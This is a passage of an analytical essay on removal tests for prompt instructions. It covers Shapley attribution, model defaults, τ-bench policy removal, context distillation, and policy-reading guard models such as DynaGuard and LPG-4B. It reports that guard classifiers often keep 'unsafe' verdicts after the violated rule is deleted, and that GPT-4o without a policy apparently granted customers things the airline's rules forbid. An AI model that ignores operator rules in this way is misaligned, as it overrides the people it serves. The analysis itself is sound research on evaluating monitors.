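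v(∅) = 0 and v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 1.

Deleting rule A has an effect of v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 0, and so does deleting rule B, v({A, B}) − v({A}) = 0. Deleting both has an effect of v({A, B}) − v(∅) = 1, so the two rules together account for the whole answer even though their separate effects sum to 0.

This happens because removing a single rule measures only what that rule adds to the rest of the prompt. If other rules already produce the same answer, it adds nothing further. Each rule therefore appears to contribute less when more rules in the prompt have the same effect.

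Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, two marksmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim. If one marksman had not fired, the victim would still have died, so by the simplest counterfactual test neither shot caused the death. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) analyses causes through what would have happened without them, but it sets aside symmetrical cases like this one because Lewis had no firm opinion about them. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), allow the test to change other conditions too. If the second marksman had held fire, the death would have depended on the first shot, and this is enough to count the first shot as a cause. The equivalent test for a prompt is to delete B and then check whether also deleting A changes the answer.

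The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the joint effect among the rules. It imagines adding the rules to an empty list one at a time, records how much each rule changes the result when it arrives, and averages this over every possible order. For a rule i in a set S of n rules, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every subset T of S that does not contain i, and |T| is the number of rules in T. With A and B there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the result from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Each rule therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 1.

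The Shapley value also has a weakness. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) objects to it using the same calculation for two AI models with identical responses. Each model gets a credit of 1/2, although the other makes it entirely redundant. Comparing this case with others makes the problem clearer. The numbers below can be read as pass rates, from 0 to 1.

| Case | Effect of deleting A | Effect of deleting B | Effect of deleting both | Shapley value of each |
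|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both rules are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each rule adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Neither rule matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one rule at a time cannot distinguish two rules that are each enough to produce the answer from two rules that do nothing. Shapley values can, but they are the same whether the rules can replace each other, need each other or work independently. These three cases differ in how the effect of removing both rules compares with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The joint effect is larger than the sum when the rules can replace each other, smaller when they need each other, and equal when they work independently.

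The problem gets worse with more copies. If any one of m identical rules is enough to produce the answer, a tester could delete all but one and see no change. Each rule's Shapley value is 1/m, so if any one of the five copies of the rule about different people were enough for an answer, each would get a fifth of the credit.

### How large the gap can be

Most published measurements of this gap come from outside prompting. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measures it inside a small network built like a language model and trained to sort. In one group, the components could compensate for one another as long as any remained. Disabling them one at a time changed accuracy by 3.1 percent on average, and disabling them together lowered it by 43.8 percent.

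An inexact copy hides less of an instruction's effect than an exact copy does. *TempShap* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which two inputs are noisy copies of the same signal. Deleting them one at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value, rather than zero. This is expected, because two noisy readings give a better estimate than one, so losing either makes the estimate worse. Two differently worded versions of a rule may likewise be only partly redundant if one is clearer than the other on some inputs.

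*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes the same failure of single removals in choosing which passages to give a model, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it in teams of AI agents where every agent has a clone. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that the failure also affects text that repeats what a model learned in training, which can score near zero.

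An instruction can have no visible effect in the full prompt but some effect in a shorter one. In one example, Zeng and colleagues gave a model an arithmetic puzzle, with instructions to convert the result to a different unit and to report a smaller number than it calculated. Deleting the instruction to report a smaller number changed none of the five sampled answers, which were all 1. When the researchers deleted the unit conversion instead, four answers were 60 and one was 30. They attribute the 30 to the instruction to report a smaller number, though one answer in five is weak evidence.

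### Methods that allow for redundancy

Computing exact Shapley values for a long prompt is impractical because a list of 38 rules has 2³⁸ subsets, or about 275 billion. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of drawing some random orders, adding the texts one by one in each order, and averaging the change each text makes. With 38 rules, each order still takes up to 39 runs of the model.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, search for the few pieces of the prompt that together most influence the output. They use a randomised search because there are too many combinations to try them all. This can find a pair of rules that matter together even when neither matters alone.

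*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Their method, RISE, scores each piece of a prompt by the information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt already gives. They argue that repetition should not earn credit, because it creates a false impression that many independent sources supported the answer. For example, if a person asks the way to a café and two people give the same correct directions, they say the credit should go mainly to the first, because the second adds nothing new.

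The RISE formula does not produce that result. Once the second person's directions are known, the first person's add nothing either, and the paper proves that exact duplicates both score zero. RISE therefore has the same limitation as a single removal. A score of zero means that a piece of text is replaceable, but it doesn't show whether the text it duplicates affected the answer.

In Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment, the prompt with no rules provides the missing comparison because it removes the whole list at once. If the model passes without any rules, then the question, the worked examples and whatever the model learned in training were enough, and overlap among the rules is not needed to explain the unchanged answer.

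## When the model would have done it anyway

Developers often write instructions for things that the model would do without them. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, a stage called post-training. After this training, the model does many things by default, such as replying in the language of the question, putting a summary at the top of a long explanation, and labelling a sentence about an Australian company as neutral. Deleting an instruction to do any of these things therefore changes nothing.

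A default and redundancy look the same when a tester deletes a single rule, but they give different results when the tester deletes all the rules. For the two interchangeable rules, v(∅) was 0, whereas with a default it is 1 and no removal has any effect. On an easy task, a model can do well by default. Without any of Luz de Araujo and Roth's rules, ChatGPT had a combined score of 93.07 on sentiment, which means that its average pass rate on the test suite was at least 87 percent.

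### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Sentiment labels are a simple case because there are only three possible answers. Yang and colleagues studied longer outputs in work they posted in 2025 and published in 2026 with two added tasks. They write about requirements, which an output can meet whether or not the prompt mentions them. A requirement becomes a specification when someone writes it into the prompt.

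The main experiment has three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing a product description. Each task has 20 requirements, such as warning travellers about weather that might affect their plans. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from prompts published by developers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed 14 by brainstorming and 25 by analysing the mistakes of smaller models. Human annotators helped select the final list.

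Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements. The researchers varied the selection across 20 prompts per task so that each requirement appeared in half of them. They ran each prompt on 100 inputs and checked every output against all 20 requirements, using either a short program or another language model. A human reviewer agreed with the language-model checks 95.6 percent of the time. The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now old.

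In 41.1 percent of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. Yet leaving a requirement out lowered average compliance by 22.6 percentage points, and by as much as 93.1 points for one requirement. Both results can hold if the losses were very uneven. If the 41.1 percent of cases with near-perfect compliance lost almost nothing, the other 58.9 percent must have lost about 38 points on average. A developer who deletes an instruction at random may therefore see no effect or one far larger than the average.

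The next table shows how often models met each kind of requirement at the 98 percent level without being told to. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Kind of requirement | Number | Met when unstated (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 41.1 |
| Format | 5 | 70.7 |
| Content | 45 | 39.9 |
| Style | 10 | 32.0 |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2 |
| Conditional | 24 | 22.9 |
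| From developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2 |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0 |
| From analysis of mistakes | 25 | 21.5 |

Format requirements did best, at 70.7 percent, probably because many users want the same things, such as a summary at the start, and models learn to provide them in post-training. That figure is rough because there were only five format requirements. Conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, did much worse. For example, a model is unlikely to mention the weather in July unless someone has anticipated that case.

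The figure for conditional requirements is also inflated, because the checker counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply to an input. A rule that applied to only one input in a hundred would pass the 98 percent threshold even if the model never followed it. Prompts that have grown case by case contain many conditional rules.

The figure for requirements from the analysis of mistakes is low partly because GPT-4o proposed them after seeing models fail to meet them. The high figure for developers' own requirements is more surprising, and suggests that developers use much of a prompt to ask for what they would get anyway. But only three of those 21 requirements were conditional, so the figure may reflect the kind of requirement developers wrote down more than any poor judgement about what the model needs.

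Some of the 41.1 percent comes from overlapping requirements rather than default behaviour. For product descriptions, one requirement is a length of at least 500 characters and another is a preferred length of at least 1,000, so a model that follows the second also meets the first, even if the prompt omits it. The travel list has a similar overlap between asking users about their interests and asking follow-up questions about their preferences. Every prompt in the main experiment contained ten other requirements, so the 41.1 percent measures how often a requirement was unnecessary given those ten. The share could be lower if the prompt listed no requirements.

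The two added tasks, health advice and lesson planning, gave similar results, but the rates were lower. Models met 83.6 percent of stated requirements and 59.5 percent of unstated ones, and reached the 98 percent threshold on 25.1 percent of the unstated ones. How much a model does by default depends on the task, who chose the requirements, and the model itself. For example, o3-mini reached the threshold in 44.7 percent of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama-3.3-70B.

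### Why defaults are less stable than instructions

A model's default behavior can match an instruction today and stop matching it when the model or the rest of the prompt changes. Yang and colleagues found that 65 percent of the requirements were met reliably without being stated under at least one combination of model and prompt. The same was true of only 41.1 percent of individual cases, so many requirements were defaults under some combinations but not others.

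They measured this variation as the standard deviation of each requirement's compliance rate across prompts. It averaged 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Much of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts with other requirements. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow made models less likely to describe error handling or software dependencies, by up to 41.1 points. After the researchers excluded requirements with such conflicts, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7.1 for unstated ones (7.9 in the main text, 7.1 in the appendix). For instance, whether a travel answer included safety advice for solo travellers varied a great deal with the rest of the prompt, even though no other requirement conflicted with it.

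Updates to the model had a similar effect. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B, using the same prompts. Most requirements held steady or improved between versions, but 22.9 percent of cases got worse. Drops of more than 20 points affected 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for the product descriptions to be easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to make them so than the May version. Both versions were called GPT-4o, so a developer might not have known about the change.

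A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows why this should happen. Let d be the strength of the default and w the extra push from stating the requirement, both measured in log-odds. The probability of compliance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + w))

when the prompt states the requirement, and the same expression with w = 0 when it does not. Now suppose that a model update, or a change to another part of the prompt, lowers the log-odds by 1.5. With w = 4, the results are as follows.

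| Default | Requirement | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (d = 1) | unstated | 73% | 38% |
| Moderate (d = 1) | stated | 99% | 97% |
| Strong (d = 4) | unstated | 98% | 92% |
| Strong (d = 4) | stated | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The same disturbance lowers compliance by 35 points in the first row and two in the second. Stating a requirement pushes compliance so close to 100 percent that a moderate shift barely changes it. The strong default can mislead a tester. Before the update, removing the instruction lowers compliance by only two points, which a small test would miss. After the update, removing it lowers compliance by almost eight points.

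There is also reason to expect updates to change defaults more than instructed behaviour. Companies train and test each new model to follow instructions better. They have no similar commitment to keeping habits that nobody requested, and a company that decides its model's answers are too long may change many of them at once. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that updates tend to improve compliance with stated requirements but change default behaviours.

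A developer who relies on a default may take a long time to notice that it has gone. The researchers give a formula for how many outputs someone must read to have a probability P of spotting at least one failure:

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − r × q × n),

where r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, q the share of those on which the model violates it, and n the chance that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, then r × q × n is 0.1. A 95 percent chance of spotting a failure takes 29 outputs. If the reader notices only half of the violations, it takes 59. The same arithmetic applies to removal tests, so ten unchanged answers are weak evidence that a model follows a conditional rule by default.

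### Removing a company's whole policy

Defaults matter more when a model takes actions than when it only writes text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to a customer and use software tools to read and change the company's database. In each task, another language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging an item or cancelling a flight. The agent's system prompt contains the company's policy, a document of rules and procedures.

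There are 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. An agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the one correct state and its messages contain any information the task requires. In one experiment, the researchers removed the policy from the system prompt, taking out all its rules at once, but still scored the agents against it. The last column below is the drop in score divided by the original score.

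| Model and company | With policy (%) | Without policy (%) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2 | 56.8 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, retail | 20.0 | 14.5 | 28% |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2 | 10.8 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8 | 9.6 | 11% |

These models are now old, but the differences between the rows are still informative. The retail rules are close to common sense, while the airline rules are more arbitrary. For example, the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and the cabin. Without the rules, GPT-4o could still do most of the retail work but lost two thirds of its airline successes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents succeeded at retail mostly by using the tools in a common-sense way.

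GPT-3.5's airline score also barely moved, but here the reason is that it was already too low to fall much. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 could not process the complex rules. The drop of 1.2 points is about half a task per run, smaller than the gap between the two scores the paper gives for GPT-4o on the airline tasks with the policy (33.2 and 35.2). A small drop from a low score may only mean that the model could not use the rules, so it does not point to a default or redundancy the way a small drop from a high score does. On retail, GPT-3.5 lost more than a quarter of its successes, so it made some use of the simpler policy.

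The tools enforced some of the retail rules, so common sense is not the only explanation for GPT-4o's retail result. The retail policy allows exchanges only for delivered orders, and the exchange tool returns an error for any other order. Deleting the policy therefore left this rule in force, and an agent that broke it would see the error and could correct itself. The airline's booking tool, by contrast, leaves the agent to work out how many bags the customer must pay for. Such checks may explain some of the difference between the two companies, but the published scores do not separate their effect from that of the model's own defaults.

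The scoring also missed some violations. Agents are supposed to get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a return. An agent that skips this step but makes the right return is still scored as a success, because the database ends up in the correct state. If removing the policy made agents ask for confirmation less often, the scores would not show it.

In many airline tasks, the correct response is to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. A later audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), reports that an agent that does nothing succeeds on 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. GPT-4o without the policy scored only 10.8 percent on the airline tasks. If both papers used the same tasks, then in at least 27 percent of them GPT-4o failed where doing nothing would have succeeded, and it could only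 have failed those by changing the database. Its default was apparently to give customers what they asked for, including things that the airline's rules forbid. The policy was needed to stop this, which is why removing it lowered the score so much.

### Newer tests without the rules

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to this benchmark, compared two versions of a policy for a new telephone-support domain instead of removing the policy. With the policies in place, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent on retail and 56 percent on airline tasks, so removing them could reduce compliance more in newer models than in GPT-4o.

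*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks. Agents normally search about 700 documents for the bank's products and procedures. When the researchers removed these documents and left only a default policy, average success fell to about 2 percent, all of it from two tasks that check whether an agent avoids inventing information. The average was 32 percent when agents received exactly the documents they needed. However, besides rules, the documents contained product details and the names of tools that the agent could not otherwise find, so even an agent with perfect judgement about banking would have failed without them.

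*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a test that left more room for the model's default behavior. An agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 46.2 percent of 26 tasks with no policies, 71.8 percent with two and 78.2 percent with five. It reached nearly three fifths of its best score without any policy. One helpful policy specified which questions the agent could not answer. Without it, the agent tried to answer them by asking for irrelevant details or calling unrelated tools. Another policy contained a warning about tools that were known to fail. A model cannot learn such facts from general training because they are specific to one company's software.

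The clearest recent results come from tasks whose rules deliberately go against habit. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary goals on a computer or a simulated robot, along with an arbitrary rule about how to reach them, such as an unusual text format or stacking order. Each task has three versions with the same goal but different rules, so an agent that follows a fixed habit can satisfy at most one. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, completed 25 of 37 computer tasks (67.6 percent) when it had the rule in writing and two (5.4 percent) when it had only the goal. Two smaller models fell from 24.3 to 2.7 percent and from 21.6 to 8.1 percent. *ICLWorld* describes the remaining successes as lucky guesses, in which something on the screen happened to suggest the right rule.

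So strong current models depend heavily on written rules when they would otherwise behave differently. GPT-4o's small drop on retail in 2024 is evidence about the tools and how ordinary the retail rules were, not a general measure of how much models attend to policies.

### Rules trained into the model

So far the match between default and instruction has been a by-product of general training. Developers can also create it on purpose, by training a model until it behaves as if a particular text were in its prompt. The usual method is context distillation. It starts with a model that has the text c in its prompt and records how the model responds to many inputs x. A copy of the model then sees the same inputs without c, and training adjusts the copy's parameters θ to make its responses match. In symbols, training minimises

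E_x [ KL( p(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ],

where y is the response and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

The main motive is to save the time and computing power needed to process a long system prompt on every request. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for this kind of training, since they would otherwise have to be included for as long as the model is in use. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a variant of the method to system prompts for medical and safety tasks.

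If the training works, the new model no longer needs the text, so removing it should change the answer little. But the formula guarantees only that the new model without c matches the old model with c. It doesn't specify what the new model does with c. A model trained to be brief might become even briefer if the prompt also asks for brevity, and deleting that request would then change the answer.

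Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in a 2024 paper of that name, applies a related idea to safety rules. The model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt and reasons about them in writing. The training examples keep the reasoning and the answer but leave out the rules, so the model learns to recall them while it reasons. Its answers may still depend on a rule in the ordinary sense, but it now recalls that rule from training. Removal tests define reliance as dependence on text in the prompt, so they would find none here.

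#### Training on a policy document

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to train whole company policies into two open 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-3. They replaced the policy in the prompt with a short identifier that the model could learn to associate with the rules.

Their simple method is fine-tuning on worked examples of the agent completing tasks correctly. The full method adds an earlier round of training on material about the policy itself. To produce this material, a language model sorts the policy's statements into facts, required behaviours and conditional rules. It writes paraphrases and questions with answers for the facts, and demonstrations for the behaviours. For the conditional rules, it invents many situations in which the agent must work out what the rule implies.

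The researchers first tested this on artificial policies, whose rules they could make more or less complicated. Depth in the table is the number of nested if-else conditions an agent must work through. The scores are success rates in percent. Both training methods used 30,000 worked examples.

| Model and depth | Policy in prompt | Simple fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, depth 1 | 7 | 98 | 99 |
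| Qwen-2.5, depth 2 | 4 | 59 | 90 |
| Qwen-2.5, depth 3 | 1 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen-3, depth 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen-3, depth 2 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen-3, depth 3 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

Qwen-2.5 could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt but followed it well after training. Its success cannot come from common sense, because it scored between 0 and 4 percent after simple fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. Qwen-3 was much better at using the written policy, and training never quite matched that performance. Rules with more nested conditions were harder to teach both models. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that models were less likely to meet conditional requirements by default than universal ones.

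Liu and colleagues then applied the method to a simplified τ-bench, in which Qwen-3 received the whole request at once instead of talking to a customer. It succeeded on 26.96 percent of tasks with the policy in the prompt, 23.48 percent after simple fine-tuning without the policy, and 28.70 percent after the full method, with inputs about a third shorter.

The three percentages correspond exactly to 31, 27 and 33 tasks out of 115, the number of retail tasks in the original benchmark. Each comes from a single run, so a lead of two tasks is too small to show that the trained model does better than the prompted one. If these are the retail tasks, an untrained Qwen-3 might also do nearly as well without the policy, since GPT-4o lost little on them when Yao and colleagues deleted it. We need that untrained score as a baseline before we can credit the training with putting the policy into the model.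 The results on the artificial policies, where a model's defaults are useless, are much better evidence that the method works.

In these experiments, a model could get better at following rules while getting worse at stating them. The researchers asked Qwen-3 questions about the most complicated policy and scored its answers from 0 to 100. With the policy in the prompt, the model scored 76. After the full method with 1,000 worked examples, it scored 59, and with 30,000 examples only 13, even though its success on the tasks had risen from 16 to 47 percent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on worked examples teaches solutions to the tasks more than an understanding of the rules. A tester therefore cannot tell whether a model has absorbed a rule by asking it to recite the rule. The trained models also did badly when a new policy replaced the one they had learned.

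The identifier matters for removal tests as well. The trained model's prompt contained no policy text, but the identifier pointed to a policy. Ordinary prompts can contain similar cues, such as a company's name or the title of a well-known style guide. Someone who deletes a list of rules but leaves its heading may be testing whether the model remembers the rules, rather than what it does without them.

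The result of a removal test can also depend on the inputs used. A rule in the prompt is present for every input, whereas behaviour that comes from training may appear only on inputs that resemble the training examples. Suppose a company trains its refund rules into a model using short, single requests. If it then deletes the rules from the prompt and tests with more short requests, the answers will probably stay the same. But the written rules might still have made a difference when a customer asked about a refund halfway through a long conversation about something else.

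## When removing the rule should change the answer

For most of the rules so far, the correct answer was the same with or without the rule in the prompt. With guard models, which are classifiers that screen messages, removing a rule can change the correct answer.

Older guards learn a fixed list of harms in training, such as violence and self-harm, but businesses often need rules that no such list contains. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Offering a refund isn't harmful in general, so a guard trained on a fixed list would allow it. Newer guards therefore read the operator's policy in the prompt, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the guard.

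Suppose a shop's policy has three rules: do not give discounts, do not discuss religion, and only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days. If a chatbot offers a customer 10 percent off, the correct verdict is "unsafe", but only because of the discount rule. If the shop deletes that rule, the correct verdict on the same conversation becomes "safe", meaning only that it complies with the remaining rules.

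Let V be the set of all the rules in S that the conversation x breaks. Then

y(x, S) = unsafe and y(x, S ∖ V) = safe.

The tester has to delete all of V. If the chatbot had also discussed religion, deleting only the discount rule would leave "unsafe" as the correct verdict.

A guard that enforces unlisted rules can't be loosened when the operator has good reason to do so, for example to let a medical chatbot use anatomical terms. If its verdicts don't depend on the list, they may also stay the same when the operator adds a rule. Some operators might still want a guard that flags bomb-making instructions even after someone deletes the rule against them.

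### Deleting only the violated rule

Li and colleagues ran this test in *LPG*, which they posted in May 2026. They tested three models: Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters; a version of it that reasons in writing before it answers; and DynaGuard-8B, the guard that Hoover and colleagues trained to apply policies in the prompt. There were three conditions:

- the full policy
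- no policy at all
- the policy without the rule or rules that the conversation breaks

When the researchers deleted only the violated rules, Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82 percent. DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard of the three, did so in 36 percent.

When they deleted the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and the F1 score for catching violations fell from between 26.9 and 56.6 percent to below 6 percent. These drops occurred only because the answers were still scored against the original labels. With no rules in the prompt, no conversation could violate one, so "safe" was the correct verdict every time.

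DynaGuard-8B flagged almost nothing when it had no rules, but it still flagged most of the violating conversations when it had every rule except the one they broke. Together, these results suggest that its verdict depended much more on whether it had a list of rules than on whether the list contained the right one.

Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard to apply policies weakened an ability that ordinary models retain. Their comparison does not establish this, because DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the Qwen3 models they tested and was trained from a different starting model. Showing that the ability weakened would require running the same test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after the training.

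### What the flip rate counts

The flip rate here is the share of violating conversations whose verdict correctly changes to "safe". This description does not specify whether a conversation counts as a success if the model already called it safe under the full policy. If it does, the measure favours a model that rarely flags anything.

Suppose one guard ignores the rules and flags 10 of 100 violations. Its verdicts stay the same after the deletion, so 90 of the 100 are "safe" and it scores 90 percent. Another guard flags 90 violations and correctly changes half of those verdicts when the rules are deleted. It ends with 10 + 45 = 55 safe verdicts and scores 55 percent, even though it's the only one that uses the rules.

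The published scores allow a rough check on how much this matters. The F1 scores in the removal test match those that Li and colleagues report for a modified version of DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' test set, so the flip rates probably come from DynaBench too. The original set has 543 conversations, and the percentages that *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports for several guards imply that 267 of them are violations. We can use this count and the published accuracy and F1 to calculate how many violations each model flagged on the original set. For DynaGuard-8B, *AdaGuard* reports the share of violations flagged directly. The last column below assumes that the flip rate counts every violation and that no deletion made a model flag a new conversation.

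| Model | Violations flagged under the full policy | Reported flip rate | Implied share of flagged cases that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35 of 267 (13%) | 64% | impossible |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 101 of 267 (38%) | 82% | 52% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 184 of 267 (69%) | 36% | 7% |

Qwen3-4B already called 87 percent of the violations safe, so a rate that counted all of them should be at least 87 percent, not 64. The researchers probably counted only the conversations each model had flagged. In that case, Qwen3-4B's 64 percent is based on about 35 conversations at most, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The three rates would also describe different sets of conversations, and the few that Qwen3-4B flagged may have been the most obvious violations.

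DynaGuard-8B does badly on either reading. It changed somewhere between 7 and 36 percent of the verdicts it should have changed. The ranking of the other two models is less certain.

Another possible objection is that "unsafe" was still correct because a remaining rule covered the conversation. Li and colleagues deleted every rule that the labels listed as violated, but a violation can be missing from the labels. The policies in DynaBench's test set have 13.8 rules on average. If each of 13 remaining rules had a 2 percent chance of being an unlisted violation, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 percent. Unlisted violations could explain some of the unchanged verdicts. They could explain most of DynaGuard-8B's only if the labels were incomplete for most of the conversations the model flagged, which seems unlikely for a set that people largely wrote by hand.

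*LPG* shows that one specialised guard often kept its verdict after the only listed reason for it was removed, but not how common this is among guards or what this guard was using instead.

### The same test on LPG

Li and colleagues also built a guard, LPG-4B, to fix the problem, but they do not report its flip rate. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues measured it in August 2026 in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, using a design that avoids both objections.

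Their rules set numerical limits that depend on a category. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts with balances up to $1,000 for retail customers and $5,000 for institutions. The bank breaks this rule if it applies the simplified checks to a retail account holding $2,500, but not if it applies them to an institutional account with the same balance. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts.

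The researchers gave LPG-4B 200 violating cases, each with the violated rule and four rules from unrelated fields, so that no remaining rule could cover the case once the violated one was removed. LPG-4B flagged 182 of the 200, and the researchers computed the rates from only those 182.

| Change to the list of rules | Correct verdict | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the violated rule | safe | 44.5% |
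| Delete every rule | safe | 44.5% |
| Swap in the version that permits the conduct | safe | 7.1% |
| Add more unrelated rules | unsafe | 2.7% |

LPG-4B therefore failed to change its verdict in more than half of the cases where the violated rule had been removed. Unlike DynaGuard-8B, it kept flagging many conversations even when it was given no rules. The two tests used very different material, so comparing 44.5 percent with 36 percent doesn't show which guard is better.

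A rule permitting the conduct changed fewer verdicts than having no rule. The permissive version has nearly the same wording as the violated one, with only the limits exchanged, so a guard that reacts to whether the rule and the case share a topic would treat both versions alike.

The swap is also a harder task than the deletion. To pass, a model must identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. A model that reads the rule but gets the comparison wrong will also fail, so the 7.1 percent partly measures skill at applying this kind of rule. The deletion needs no arithmetic, which makes 44.5 percent the better measure of how much the verdict depended on the rule.

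Sadhu and colleagues' larger benchmark supports this reading. It combines two rules with two cases in 200 sets of four, and each rule and each case appears equally often with each verdict, so neither alone helps in guessing the answer. LPG-4B got all four verdicts right in 1 percent of the sets, compared with 6.25 percent expected from random guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, got all four right in none of the sets when it had to answer in a single token, but in 74.4 percent of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The reasoning run used more computation and only one prompt, but it shows that even a small, old model could apply these rules if it worked through them.

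### Changing the order of the rules

A model's verdict should change when a violated rule is deleted, but not when the rules are merely reordered. Li and colleagues tested reordering on another collection, GuardSet-X, with the rules in their original order, in reverse and in random order. In the table, consistency is the average agreement of a model's verdicts across the orders, and shuffled accuracy is the mean over three altered orders.

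| Model | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.64 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.13 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.66 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.73 |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points, more than any other model, even though its verdicts were more consistent than Qwen3-4B's. The verdicts that changed must have gone mostly from right to wrong. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, changed its verdicts the most and became more accurate. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed some of the instability, just as a pass rate can miss flips.

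The high standard deviations of the consistency scores, from 31.1 to 47.5 points, add no information beyond the averages, though Li and colleagues also cite them as a sign that many verdicts change arbitrarily. When each conversation scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average. For Qwen3-4B, p = 0.7964 gives 0.4027, exactly the 40.27 points they report, and the formula also reproduces the other three standard deviations.

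When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the list of rules, 92.5 percent of LPG-4B's verdicts stayed the same, and it gave the position of the violated rule correctly 91 to 95 percent of the time. Order therefore does not seem to be its main weakness. It could find the relevant rule without basing its verdict on what the rule required.

### What the guard may be using instead

A guard can often reach the right verdict through a shortcut. It can flag harmful-sounding language, such as threats. A conversation full of threats usually breaks some rule, so this will be right most of the time without using the list of rules. If the violated rule tends to appear at a particular place in the training lists, the guard can rely on position instead. It may also have learned a general idea of harm and apply it regardless of what the operator has written.

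DynaGuard's training left room for shortcuts like these. Hoover and colleagues first trained it on 40,000 examples with custom policies and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, whose labels they turned into simple policies such as a rule against printing harmful content. In the safety half, "harmful" and "breaks the rule" meant nearly the same thing. In the other half, a language model wrote each conversation to fit the policy paired with it. The training procedure they describe does not repeat any conversation with the violated rule missing, so a guard is not penalised for recognising the style of a violating conversation instead of checking it against the list of rules.

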